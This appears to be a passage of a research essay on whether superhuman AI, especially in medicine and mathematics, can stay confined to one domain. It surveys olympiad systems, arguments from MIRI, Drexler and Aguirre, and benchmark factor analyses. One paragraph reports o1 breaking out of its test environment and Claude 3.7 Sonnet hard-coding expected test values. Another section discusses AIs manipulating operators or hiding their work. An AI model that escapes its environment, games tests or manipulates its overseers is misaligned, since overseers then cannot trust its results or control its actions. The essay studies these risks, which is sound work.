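Mathematics is harder to classify. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, which provides an objective score and something like a simulator. But they also keep inventing concepts, which they mostly explain in ordinary language. Developers have therefore tried both specialised systems and general models, often on the same test, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth 42 points in total.

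DeepMind's AlphaGeometry handles only plane geometry. It combines a symbolic engine with a language model (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). The engine uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from the given facts. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests an extra point to draw, such as the middle of a side, and the engine tries again. Trinh and colleagues trained the language model from scratch on 100 million theorems and proofs, which they generated from random diagrams.

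AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, close to the 25.9 of an average gold medallist. Its symbolic engine alone solved 14. The engine solved 11 more with AlphaGeometry's own narrow language model, but only one more with suggestions from GPT-4, a leading general model in early 2024.

Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, solved 42 of a larger set of 50 problems. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues trained some of its language models from scratch and fine-tuned others from versions of Gemini, Google's general model, that had already learned mathematics in ordinary language (*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, 2025). The two kinds learned slightly different skills and solved more problems when combined, but the wider pretraining gave no decisive advantage. This is some of the best evidence that a specialist system can do without broad pretraining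 when its domain is closed.

Plane geometry may be unusually easy for a self-contained system to handle. AlphaGeometry 2's formal language covers 88% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, but it cannot express problems with inequalities or solid shapes. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a system adding points at random solved 25 of 30 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry.

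AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, tackled the rest of olympiad mathematics by applying AlphaZero's method to Lean. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treated a proof as a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a Lean command, and the player loses a point for every move, which rewards short proofs.

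Unlike AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone, AlphaProof learned from existing code and mathematics before it began reinforcement learning. The team pretrained its 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of public code and mathematical text, a stage they describe as an essential foundation for learning from much smaller sets of formal proofs. They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The pretraining was far narrower than a general model's, but it probably left the network less confined than AlphaZero. Someone adapting it to write ordinary software could build on its pretraining in code, and would probably need less data and computing power than to train a new model.

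The complete system also relied on a general model. A fine-tuned version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to train on. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning. Gemini also generated candidate answers to contest questions that required one, and wrote easier or related versions of hard problems for AlphaProof to train on during the contest.

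At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. Experts had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems (about counting and arrangement). Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, observes that systems of this generation searched "a narrow space fixed in advance" and relied on automatic checks of every candidate. Much the same conditions allowed AlphaZero to succeed.

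### General models since 2025

A year later, general models did better. At the 2025 IMO, an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems for 35 points, a gold-medal score, according to Liu. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time allowed to students, and former medallists graded them. The contest's official graders gave Google's Gemini Deep Think the same score.

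Gemini was partly specialised for mathematics. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the team trained it further with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some tips for IMO problems. But it started as a broad model, and the result was not confined to mathematics. Two months later, a version of Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level in a university programming contest, according to Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*.

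Aristotle, a formal system that produces proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems that year, after people had translated the questions for it (*Aristotle*, 2025). Its design was less narrow than AlphaGeometry's, though, with a model of more than 200 billion parameters and a good deal of informal reasoning alongside the Lean proofs.

General models soon caught up in plane geometry too. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on 13,000 geometry examples and connected it to a symbolic engine. It solved 44 of 50 problems, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry 2. Zhao and colleagues report using 0.004% as much training data as AlphaGeometry 2. That figure excludes the data the language model had already been trained on, so it shows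 only how little more a developer needs to specialise a general model in geometry.

By 2026, training specialists from general models had become standard practice. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematical specialists from the general model Nemotron 3 Ultra and ran them together with the original. The three models scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, reaching the gold threshold without a formal prover.

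Olympiad problems have known solutions and use a fairly stable set of ideas. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder, especially its top level, Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI reports 98% for a later general model in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems when GPT-5.4 Pro was tested. That access doesn't seem to have helped the model, which scored 25% on those problems and 55% on the other 20.

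General models have also produced new mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's general model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the Lean language and its library of proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) puts its length at more than 250,000 pages in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, which passed formal checks by two independent verifiers. The narrow tool's role was important, but it was to check the proof.

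These successes are uneven. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%). Specialised orchestrators can also improve a general model's results, as MAI-DxO does in medicine. In Liu's notes, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry even with an expert's guidance, while Pharos, a mathematics orchestrator that runs on the same model, found one in 20 hours. Liu works on these orchestrators and selected the examples, so they illustrate what is possible but are little evidence of how often it happens.

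The move to general models has at least two possible explanations. One is that breadth helps directly, at least within mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using a construction from algebraic number theory, a very different branch of mathematics. A system as narrow as AlphaGeometry could not have expressed that idea. Another possible explanation is that general models lead because companies spend far more on them. We can't tell from these results which explanation is right, because none of them comes from comparing a general model with an equally large one trained only on mathematics. The results also don't show that knowledge of law or medicine helps in proving theorems.

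OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the leading model in software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work, so a university that licenses it for mathematics today gets all of those abilities as well. Medicine is at least as open-ended as research mathematics and has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to verify answers. A developer who wants a confined medical system could build specialists for the closed parts of medicine, such as reading scans. To confine a system with the range of MAI-DxO, the developer would have to teach it language and reasoning without building on a general model, or else narrow a general model, and none of the teams behind these systems did either.

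## Theoretical arguments: whether deep skill in one domain requires breadth

Deep skill doesn't always require breadth, since AlphaZero and AlphaFold are superhuman without it. It is unclear whether the same is true in a field like medicine, where the work depends on language and on people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, think that a system that keeps improving at medicine will become good at solving problems in general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technologies, see more promise in specialized systems. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a difficult skill is made up of simpler skills that other fields also use.

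### The argument from prerequisites

Most difficult skills depend on simpler ones, as long division depends on multiplication. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, uses this example to explain *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which reports that neural networks struggled to learn some composite puzzles unless they also trained on the simpler puzzles within them. IAIFI suggests that this is part of why large general models beat narrow ones, since internet text includes practice at every level of difficulty.

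But multiplication is still arithmetic, and a developer could teach a network all of arithmetic without any history or chemistry. The argument therefore has to show that a skill's prerequisites reach beyond its own domain. If a skill s depends directly on the skills r₁, …, rₖ, its full set of prerequisites is

P(s) = {r₁, …, rₖ} ∪ P(r₁) ∪ … ∪ P(rₖ)

and P is empty for a skill that depends on nothing simpler. A system with skill s must have everything in P(s), at least to the level that s demands, but it can lack everything else.

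*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) contains a formal model of learning built on the same idea. In it, a language model acquires a skill only when it has learned all the skill's prerequisites on the level below and at least one concept connected with the skill. If every skill had three prerequisites and no two skills shared any, a skill on the fourth level would rest on 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 simpler ones. Real skills share many prerequisites, which makes P(s) smaller but also makes more of it useful in other fields.

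The formal model assumes that skills have prerequisites, so it isn't evidence that medical skills have broad ones. In the model, two skills combine only if the training text connects them often enough, and more advanced skills need more connections. A system could therefore have all the component skills of programming and still be unable to program, which weakens the case for automatic breadth.

A medical system that cannot program would still be closer to being able to than a system that started from nothing. If medicine and programming share most of their prerequisites, this inability is a weak capability limit, because someone could teach the system to program with little additional training.

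### What a difficult diagnosis requires

One patient in Microsoft's study had drunk hand sanitiser, but a general model working without the orchestrator wrongly blamed an antibiotic. To diagnose a similar patient, a system that can ask questions or order tests needs at least five abilities, all of which are useful in other domains.

| Ability | Use in this case | Uses in other fields |
|---|---|---|
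| Language | Working out that "the stuff by the door" means a sanitiser dispenser | Law, teaching, fraud |
| Causal inference | Asking whether the patient would be ill without the antibiotic | Economics, accident investigation, software repair |
| Probability | Changing its estimates after each result | Insurance, forecasting |
| Planning tests under a budget | Asking a cheap question before paying for a scan | Engineering, scientific research |
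| Judging a patient's account | Allowing for a patient who hides their drinking | Negotiation, policing, manipulation |

The probability is the easiest part to write down. Suppose the system initially rates the antibiotic as four times as likely a cause as poisoning. A blood test comes back positive in 90% of poisonings and 5% of reactions to the antibiotic. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of poisoning by 90/5 = 18, from 1:4 to 18:4, and the probability of poisoning rises from 20% to about 82%. Nothing in this calculation is specific to medicine, and an engineer could use it to decide which of two parts had failed.

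The same rule applies to judging the patient's account, but the system has to estimate how people behave. If 70% of patients who had drunk sanitiser would deny it, and practically everyone who hadn't would deny it too, a denial multiplies the odds of poisoning by only 0.7, so the system should still consider poisoning. To estimate that 70%, the system has to predict how often patients will lie, perhaps because they feel ashamed or fear losing their treatment. A system that can predict when people lie about drinking has learned something that would also help it question or deceive a witness.

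All five abilities in the table look general partly because of their labels. Causal inference, probabilistic reasoning and planning can each exist in a form that works only on medical findings. AlphaZero plans better than any chess player, but its chess network can plan only in chess. The older diagnostic programs that Horvitz worked on weighed evidence with explicit probabilities, but only for the diseases in their tables.

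Skills in language and in judging people are much harder to narrow, because nobody can list in advance which details of a patient's life will matter. A system that questions patients itself needs broad knowledge of ordinary life, so the argument from prerequisites succeeds here. But the system may need that knowledge only at the level of a competent nurse, and the example requires it to be superhuman only at diagnosing diseases. It also doesn't need the skills in programming, finance or AI research that MAI-DxO's underlying models have because their developers built them for general use.

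### Whether strong problem-solving is general by nature

MIRI argues more broadly in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) that "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world", and that an AI can't keep getting better at medical reasoning without starting to infer what that world is like. For example, a blood test at three in the morning often means that a doctor was worried, so a model that predicts hospital records well also learns about doctors. MIRI expects that a sufficiently powerful system could work out programming and machine learning for itself, as humanity did.

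The comparison with humanity is probably the best evidence for this view. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, yet humans can now write software. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) replies that people are really specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with a computer.

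Human ability isn't universal, but a system with only human breadth would still be general enough to cause the problems that worry MIRI, so the chess example doesn't answer the argument. A better reply is that humans are a poor example of narrow training leading to broad ability. Our ancestors had to find food, make tools and live among rivals, which is far more varied training than a database of protein structures.

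MIRI's argument is most convincing for systems that keep improving indefinitely. A medical system that did so would eventually learn all it could from medical facts alone, and would need a wider understanding to improve further. But the argument doesn't establish when this would happen. It shows that a superhuman doctor must be a general reasoner only if this would happen before the system overtook the best doctors, which is the point in dispute.

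Although MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone, it doesn't assume that deep skill in one domain requires breadth. It thinks a carefully narrowed system could possibly produce cures for cancer and many age-related diseases before it showed any of the warning signs that leading general models already showed in 2024. It still calls such a project extremely dangerous, knows of no more than about ten people it would trust to run one, and would prefer that nobody tried.

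In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs tend to become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Another is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the exact values that the tests expected. Both are general models, so they are weak evidence about a system limited to medicine. The examples also show initiative, which a system can have without breadth.

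### Whether competition favours agents and generalists

Even if confined specialists are possible, buyers may not want them. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will replace tool AIs, which give answers and leave people to act on them, with agent AIs, which act on their own. One reason is speed. If people take up a share h of the time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each of a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed. As its software improves, the firm has more reason to remove the supervisor.

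In much of medicine, the same formula gives less reason to remove people. A clinical trial takes years and a biopsy can take days, so a doctor's ten-minute review adds little to the total time. Branwen also grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, and both are strong in medicine. The pressure to remove people is greater in work such as summarising records, where the doctor is the slowest step.

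Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system good at choosing actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run. A short proof shows that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decide to do nothing except answer questions. The same reasoning would prove that the best generalist is at least as good as the best specialist, since a generalist can ignore everything it knows outside one field.

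Neither proof accounts for limits on data or model capacity. Branwen notes that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. Similarly, a generalist needs enough capacity to learn other fields without getting worse at medicine. With fixed data and capacity, a specialist could still be better.

Agency doesn't necessarily lead to breadth either. Branwen cites AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built before AlphaZero. It first learned to predict human moves, and then playing against itself took it from professional to superhuman level, but it still played only Go. Branwen's argument therefore mainly challenges the other half of Suleyman's plan, the restriction on autonomy. It counts against a domain limit only where acting well takes varied skills. A medical agent that searches the internet and writes its own analysis software needs more general ability than a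 system that only names diseases.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation because they think it improves performance. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem, so a method does well by fitting the kind of problem it faces. They add that a system with finite energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, in which the tasks compete for a network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. They expect a protein specialist such as AlphaFold to predict protein shapes better than a system that also folds laundry.

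The theorem is weaker support than it seems because it covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern that any method could learn. Medicine, law and programming are a tiny, related group by comparison, and one method may suit them all. The point about energy treats each task's energy use as separate, which ignores the prerequisites that tasks share.

A simple model of training requirements includes both considerations. Suppose that each field requires s units of training in skills common to all fields and d units in its own material. A specialist in one field then needs s + d units, while a general system covering n fields needs s + nd. A developer who wants only one field should build the specialist, as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. But a company that sells to all n fields would need n(s + d) units to train separate specialists. Training one general system instead saves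 (n − 1)s units, which helps to explain why companies build a general model first and adapt it afterwards. Negative transfer would reduce the saving.

The same quantities determine how well a specialist stays limited to its field. Teaching it another field takes d, whereas training a new system in that field takes s + d. If s is 90 and d is 10, someone could teach a medical system to program with a tenth of the resources needed to train a new system, so the limit would be weak. Starting from the medical system would save only a tenth if s is 10 and d is 90, and the limit would be nearly as strong as AlphaZero's. No theorem gives these numbers for medicine and programming, so researchers have to measure them.

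Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal would make it harder to confine AI to one domain, and they don't try to defend such confinement. They want systems that start from generic knowledge and can quickly learn to exceed humans at any useful task, so a medical system built this way would need only a short course of training to move into other fields. They also accept that a general model can specialise internally by sending different questions to different parts of its network. Such a model might perform as well as a separate specialist, but a thief who copied it would get all the parts.

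Drexler's argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is more directly about safety. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, including some that develop new services on request. No single service needs every ability, so society could have superintelligent help with any task without building one superintelligent agent. Drexler also argues that optimisation narrows a system, because the harder a developer optimises a component for a bounded task, the less time and computing power the component has for anything else.

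That holds when a developer minimises the cost of running one component. It is less reliable when the developer minimises the cost of building many, because reusing a general model is then cheaper, as the cost model suggests. Microsoft's diagnostic system is a service in Drexler's sense, with a clear task and a matching interface, but it runs on general models.

Drexler argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge, and that broad knowledge can improve a service such as translation. Some of the controls he lists, including small models and training on a restricted curriculum, could limit what a service is capable of. But his model as a whole depends more on limiting the tasks each service performs. He acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that such services would make general agents easier to build.

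Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, also favour tools over general agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one of these properties are the easiest to manage, and those with two are more useful but also more dangerous. He would prohibit superhuman systems with all three. His "Tool AI" can be quite general if it is passive or only moderately capable, so narrowness is one of several ways to avoid the most dangerous combination.

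This position gives the best theoretical support for Suleyman's plan, which restricts both domain and autonomy. A superhuman medical system that only answered questions would have intelligence without generality or autonomy. But Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing hard on any one of these properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He therefore wants guarantees for any system that acts on its own, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs about programs, an approach Tegmark has helped develop, will eventually provide these guarantees.

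### Designs that keep out knowledge of people

Other researchers have proposed limits that exclude one especially dangerous subject, people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that AI safety researchers should do more work on systems that don't model humans. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns that represents what people prefer, what they approve of, or how they think.

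Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason is that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI understands the people judging it. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and experts find the design convincing. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about the experts, the design is probably good, but an AI that can predict what they will approve of may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that knowledge of people makes it easier for a faulty system to manipulate its operators or hide what it is doing.

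Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes a design along these lines in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He calls it STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure its internal computations didn't involve anything else. Hubinger thinks such a system could bring enormous benefits, perhaps even cures for major illnesses.

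He doesn't think restricting the model's thoughts is enough. A model that considers only permitted subjects could still create another model that considers forbidden ones, perhaps as a step towards solving a hard engineering problem. He suggests developers would also have to stop it from creating models that pursue goals, or ensure that those models' goals are limited to their immediate task. A STEM AI also has a strategic drawback, because it couldn't help with alignment research, which involves reasoning about people, but its discoveries might make it easier for others to build dangerous systems.

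Some of medicine could meet these conditions. Predicting how a molecule binds to a protein involves no human preferences, and a developer could train a system for it on structures and measurements alone. Bedside diagnosis could not meet the conditions, because a good diagnostician has to allow for patients who conceal things, exaggerate and misremember. Psychiatry studies the human mind itself. Even medical papers contain information about their authors, and Kumar and Garrabrant warn that abstract puzzles can reveal something about the people who set them.

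MIRI suggests reducing this leakage by having a weak AI translate the facts in medical papers into a special-purpose language, without references to the wider world or traces of human psychology. Developers would then train a new AI on the translated facts alone. They could extend the idea to patients by having a doctor, or a fairly weak language model, conduct the conversation and enter coded findings for the stronger system to interpret. The whole system would still include general ability, but only at an ordinary level.

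This arrangement fails if the person at the bedside doesn't realise what "the stuff by the door" means, because the clue then never reaches the part of the system that could use it. MIRI doesn't expect the scheme to work in practice. But it is a counterexample to the claim that a superhuman diagnostician must itself be good with language, because the two abilities could be in separate systems.

A biopsy or a patient's survival can show whether a medical system's diagnosis was right, however persuasive the system was. Doctors could therefore check some of its work independently even if it did model people, an advantage that Kumar and Garrabrant's transport example lacks. They would have more trouble checking advice whose results take decades to appear.

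### Domain limits and hazard limits

A superhuman medical system that couldn't write software, trade shares or plan a military campaign would have a domain limit, meaning a restriction on the subjects it is skilled in. It might still lack a hazard limit, meaning a restriction on its ability to help cause serious harm. Doctors need to know how toxins damage the body and how pathogens spread in order to treat poisoning and prevent epidemics, so improving a system's medical skill may also improve its knowledge of these subjects.

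*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that a malicious expert wouldn't need AGI to develop a biological weapon, only a model with powerful biological abilities. It treats loss of control as a separate danger that does depend on general intelligence. Aguirre's proposed rules become stricter as systems become more general and capable, but he would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

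Whether a domain limit helps therefore depends on the type of danger. Limiting a system to medicine could make loss of control less likely. It does much less to stop a person from using the system to cause harm, and may do nothing if that harm is biological. Suleyman's phrase "virtually no existential risk" covers both dangers, but the argument from specialisation mainly addresses loss of control. Any treaty that exempted narrow AI would have the same gap on misuse unless it also named dangerous fields.

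A developer could limit an AI by excluding specific dangerous abilities rather than whole domains. A general assistant could know law, history and cookery but lack the advanced virology that would make it dangerous. Within medicine, a developer could leave out some pathogen research and keep cardiology and most of cancer care. MIRI proposes weighing abilities one by one. It treats everything a system needs to know as a safety burden, and guesses that programming, AI research and human psychology would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. That ranking mainly concerns loss of control. For misuse, parts of medicine would rank near the top, but leaving them out would make the system worse at treating infectious disease.

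## Observational studies: how closely abilities rise together across models

How firmly a medical system stays limited to medicine depends on how much of its skill other fields also use. We can't work that out from theory, but test scores are an easy place to start. Developers and outside testers have run thousands of language models on shared benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them), in subjects from law to programming. If the models that are good at medicine are nearly always good at programming too, that suggests the two abilities are coupled, although developers may simply have worked on both.

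### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained this pattern. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers now apply factor analysis, a method for finding such dimensions, to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

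Suppose that every model has some amount of general ability g. With scores rescaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, model i's score on benchmark j is

zᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The loading λⱼ measures how closely scores on benchmark j follow general ability, with 1 meaning perfectly. Its square is the share of the variation in those scores that general ability accounts for. Everything else that affects a score, such as special skills and luck, goes into eᵢⱼ. If two benchmarks share only general ability, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

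For example, two benchmarks that each have a loading of 0.76 should correlate at 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58. Models one standard deviation above the mean on one would average 0.58 standard deviations above the mean on the other. But if the scores follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of those models would be below average on the other. So models can still be uneven when loadings are fairly high.

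Some studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. If this sum, called the first component, captures a large share of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, researchers interpret it as a general factor.

### Evidence for a general factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023) published an early study of this kind, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. According to Krakauer, they analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor general achievement, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill at solving unfamiliar problems. The models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

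In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even larger factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings. Only this factor was larger than random data would produce. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The average squared loading is therefore 0.75, so a typical loading is about 0.87 and the expected correlation between two typical benchmarks is about 0.75. The 0.58 in the example above is a lower bound on the expected correlation between any two benchmarks in this set.

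Haznitrama and colleagues take the result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, in which a model completes a grid of shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but the low correlation suggests that the size of the general factor depends on which tests are included, and that text-based benchmarks may make models look more uniform than they are.

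Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 when both were in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 when they were in different categories. Rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the gaps between them. A model's rank on a coding test was therefore nearly as informative about its rank in mathematics as about its rank on another coding test.

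### Epoch AI's single scale and its second dimension

Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, because a benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. The index links them through models that have taken several tests, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. It assumes that

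predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%. One unit is about the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the original scale.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. They assumed a single dimension to keep the index simple and acknowledge that this assumption isn't strictly true, so the index's existence is not evidence for a general factor. The formula's good fit is some evidence for one, though they tested the formula on the same scores they had fitted it to.

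Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham looked more systematically for what the single scale leaves out. In a principal component analysis of the index's data, the first component explained about half the variance and had only positive weights. That is less than the 75% in Haznitrama and colleagues' study, perhaps because the index's benchmarks were more varied and included tests of computer use and video understanding. The data also had many gaps, which Burnham filled with estimates based on similar models.

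The second component was only borderline significant. It gave high weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with versions calculated from benchmarks in a single domain. Most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than their general index implied, and worse at mathematics. But the mathematics gap shrank to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These domain scores can't show whether software skills have improved faster than mathematics over time, because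 the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

A developer's priorities can evidently make a model better in some domains than others, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a specialist. But this effect is very small compared with what limiting a model to one domain would require. Claude was weak at mathematics only relative to its general level.

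### Subjects that depart from the general factor

Broad categories such as "coding" could hide differences between individual subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at 56 subjects separately, using the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional knowledge. Correlations between pairs of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

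They then estimated each model's ability in every subject, along with a general trait that lies as close as possible to all 56. If r is the correlation between a subject and the general trait, the distance between them is

√(1 − r²)

A distance of 0 means the subject separates the models exactly as the general trait does, and a distance of 1 means the two are unrelated. The median distance was 0.106, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.99. A minority of subjects had much larger distances.

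| Subject | Distance from the general trait | Rank correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Virology | 0.109 | 0.981 |
| Computer security | 0.115 | 0.981 |
| Professional medicine | 0.135 | 0.988 |
| Machine learning | 0.319 | 0.847 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.535 | 0.847 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.562 | 0.901 |
| College mathematics | 0.749 | 0.442 |

The first four rows are discouraging for a developer who wants to confine a model to medicine. In this sample, the models that knew the most about clinical practice nearly always knew the most about viruses and computer security too. But these multiple-choice questions test knowledge, and a model that can answer the ones about security may be unable to break into a computer system.

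The sample of 4,272 models also contains far fewer independent cases, because about 98% of the models are variants that members of the public made from a fairly small set of base models. Most are small by current standards. The near-zero distances are partly a result of the method, which by design pulls each subject's estimates towards the general trait. This does not affect the raw correlations, which have a median of 0.916.

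Most of the subjects that correlate least with the general trait are mathematical or involve a lot of calculation. College mathematics correlates with it at only about 0.66. Mathematics may be a more separate skill, which would fit the success of narrow systems such as AlphaGeometry. But noise could explain some of the low correlation, because the mathematics questions were hard for these models, and a model that guesses among four options will get about a quarter right whatever its ability.

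Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened in newer models. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release reasoning models. Krakauer interprets this to mean that models began to differ in whether they were better at long chains of reasoning or at broad recall.

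This is weak evidence of a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then, and when scores bunch together at the top, small chance differences have a large effect on the correlations. In Haznitrama and colleagues' much larger sample, one factor still explained 75% of the variance.

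Another study seems to contradict the general factor. In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 1,000 questions from the American bar exam and 240 problems from psychology experiments on logic and probability. The correlations between legal skill and general reasoning ranged from −0.11 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that progress in a specialised field doesn't carry over to reasoning in general.

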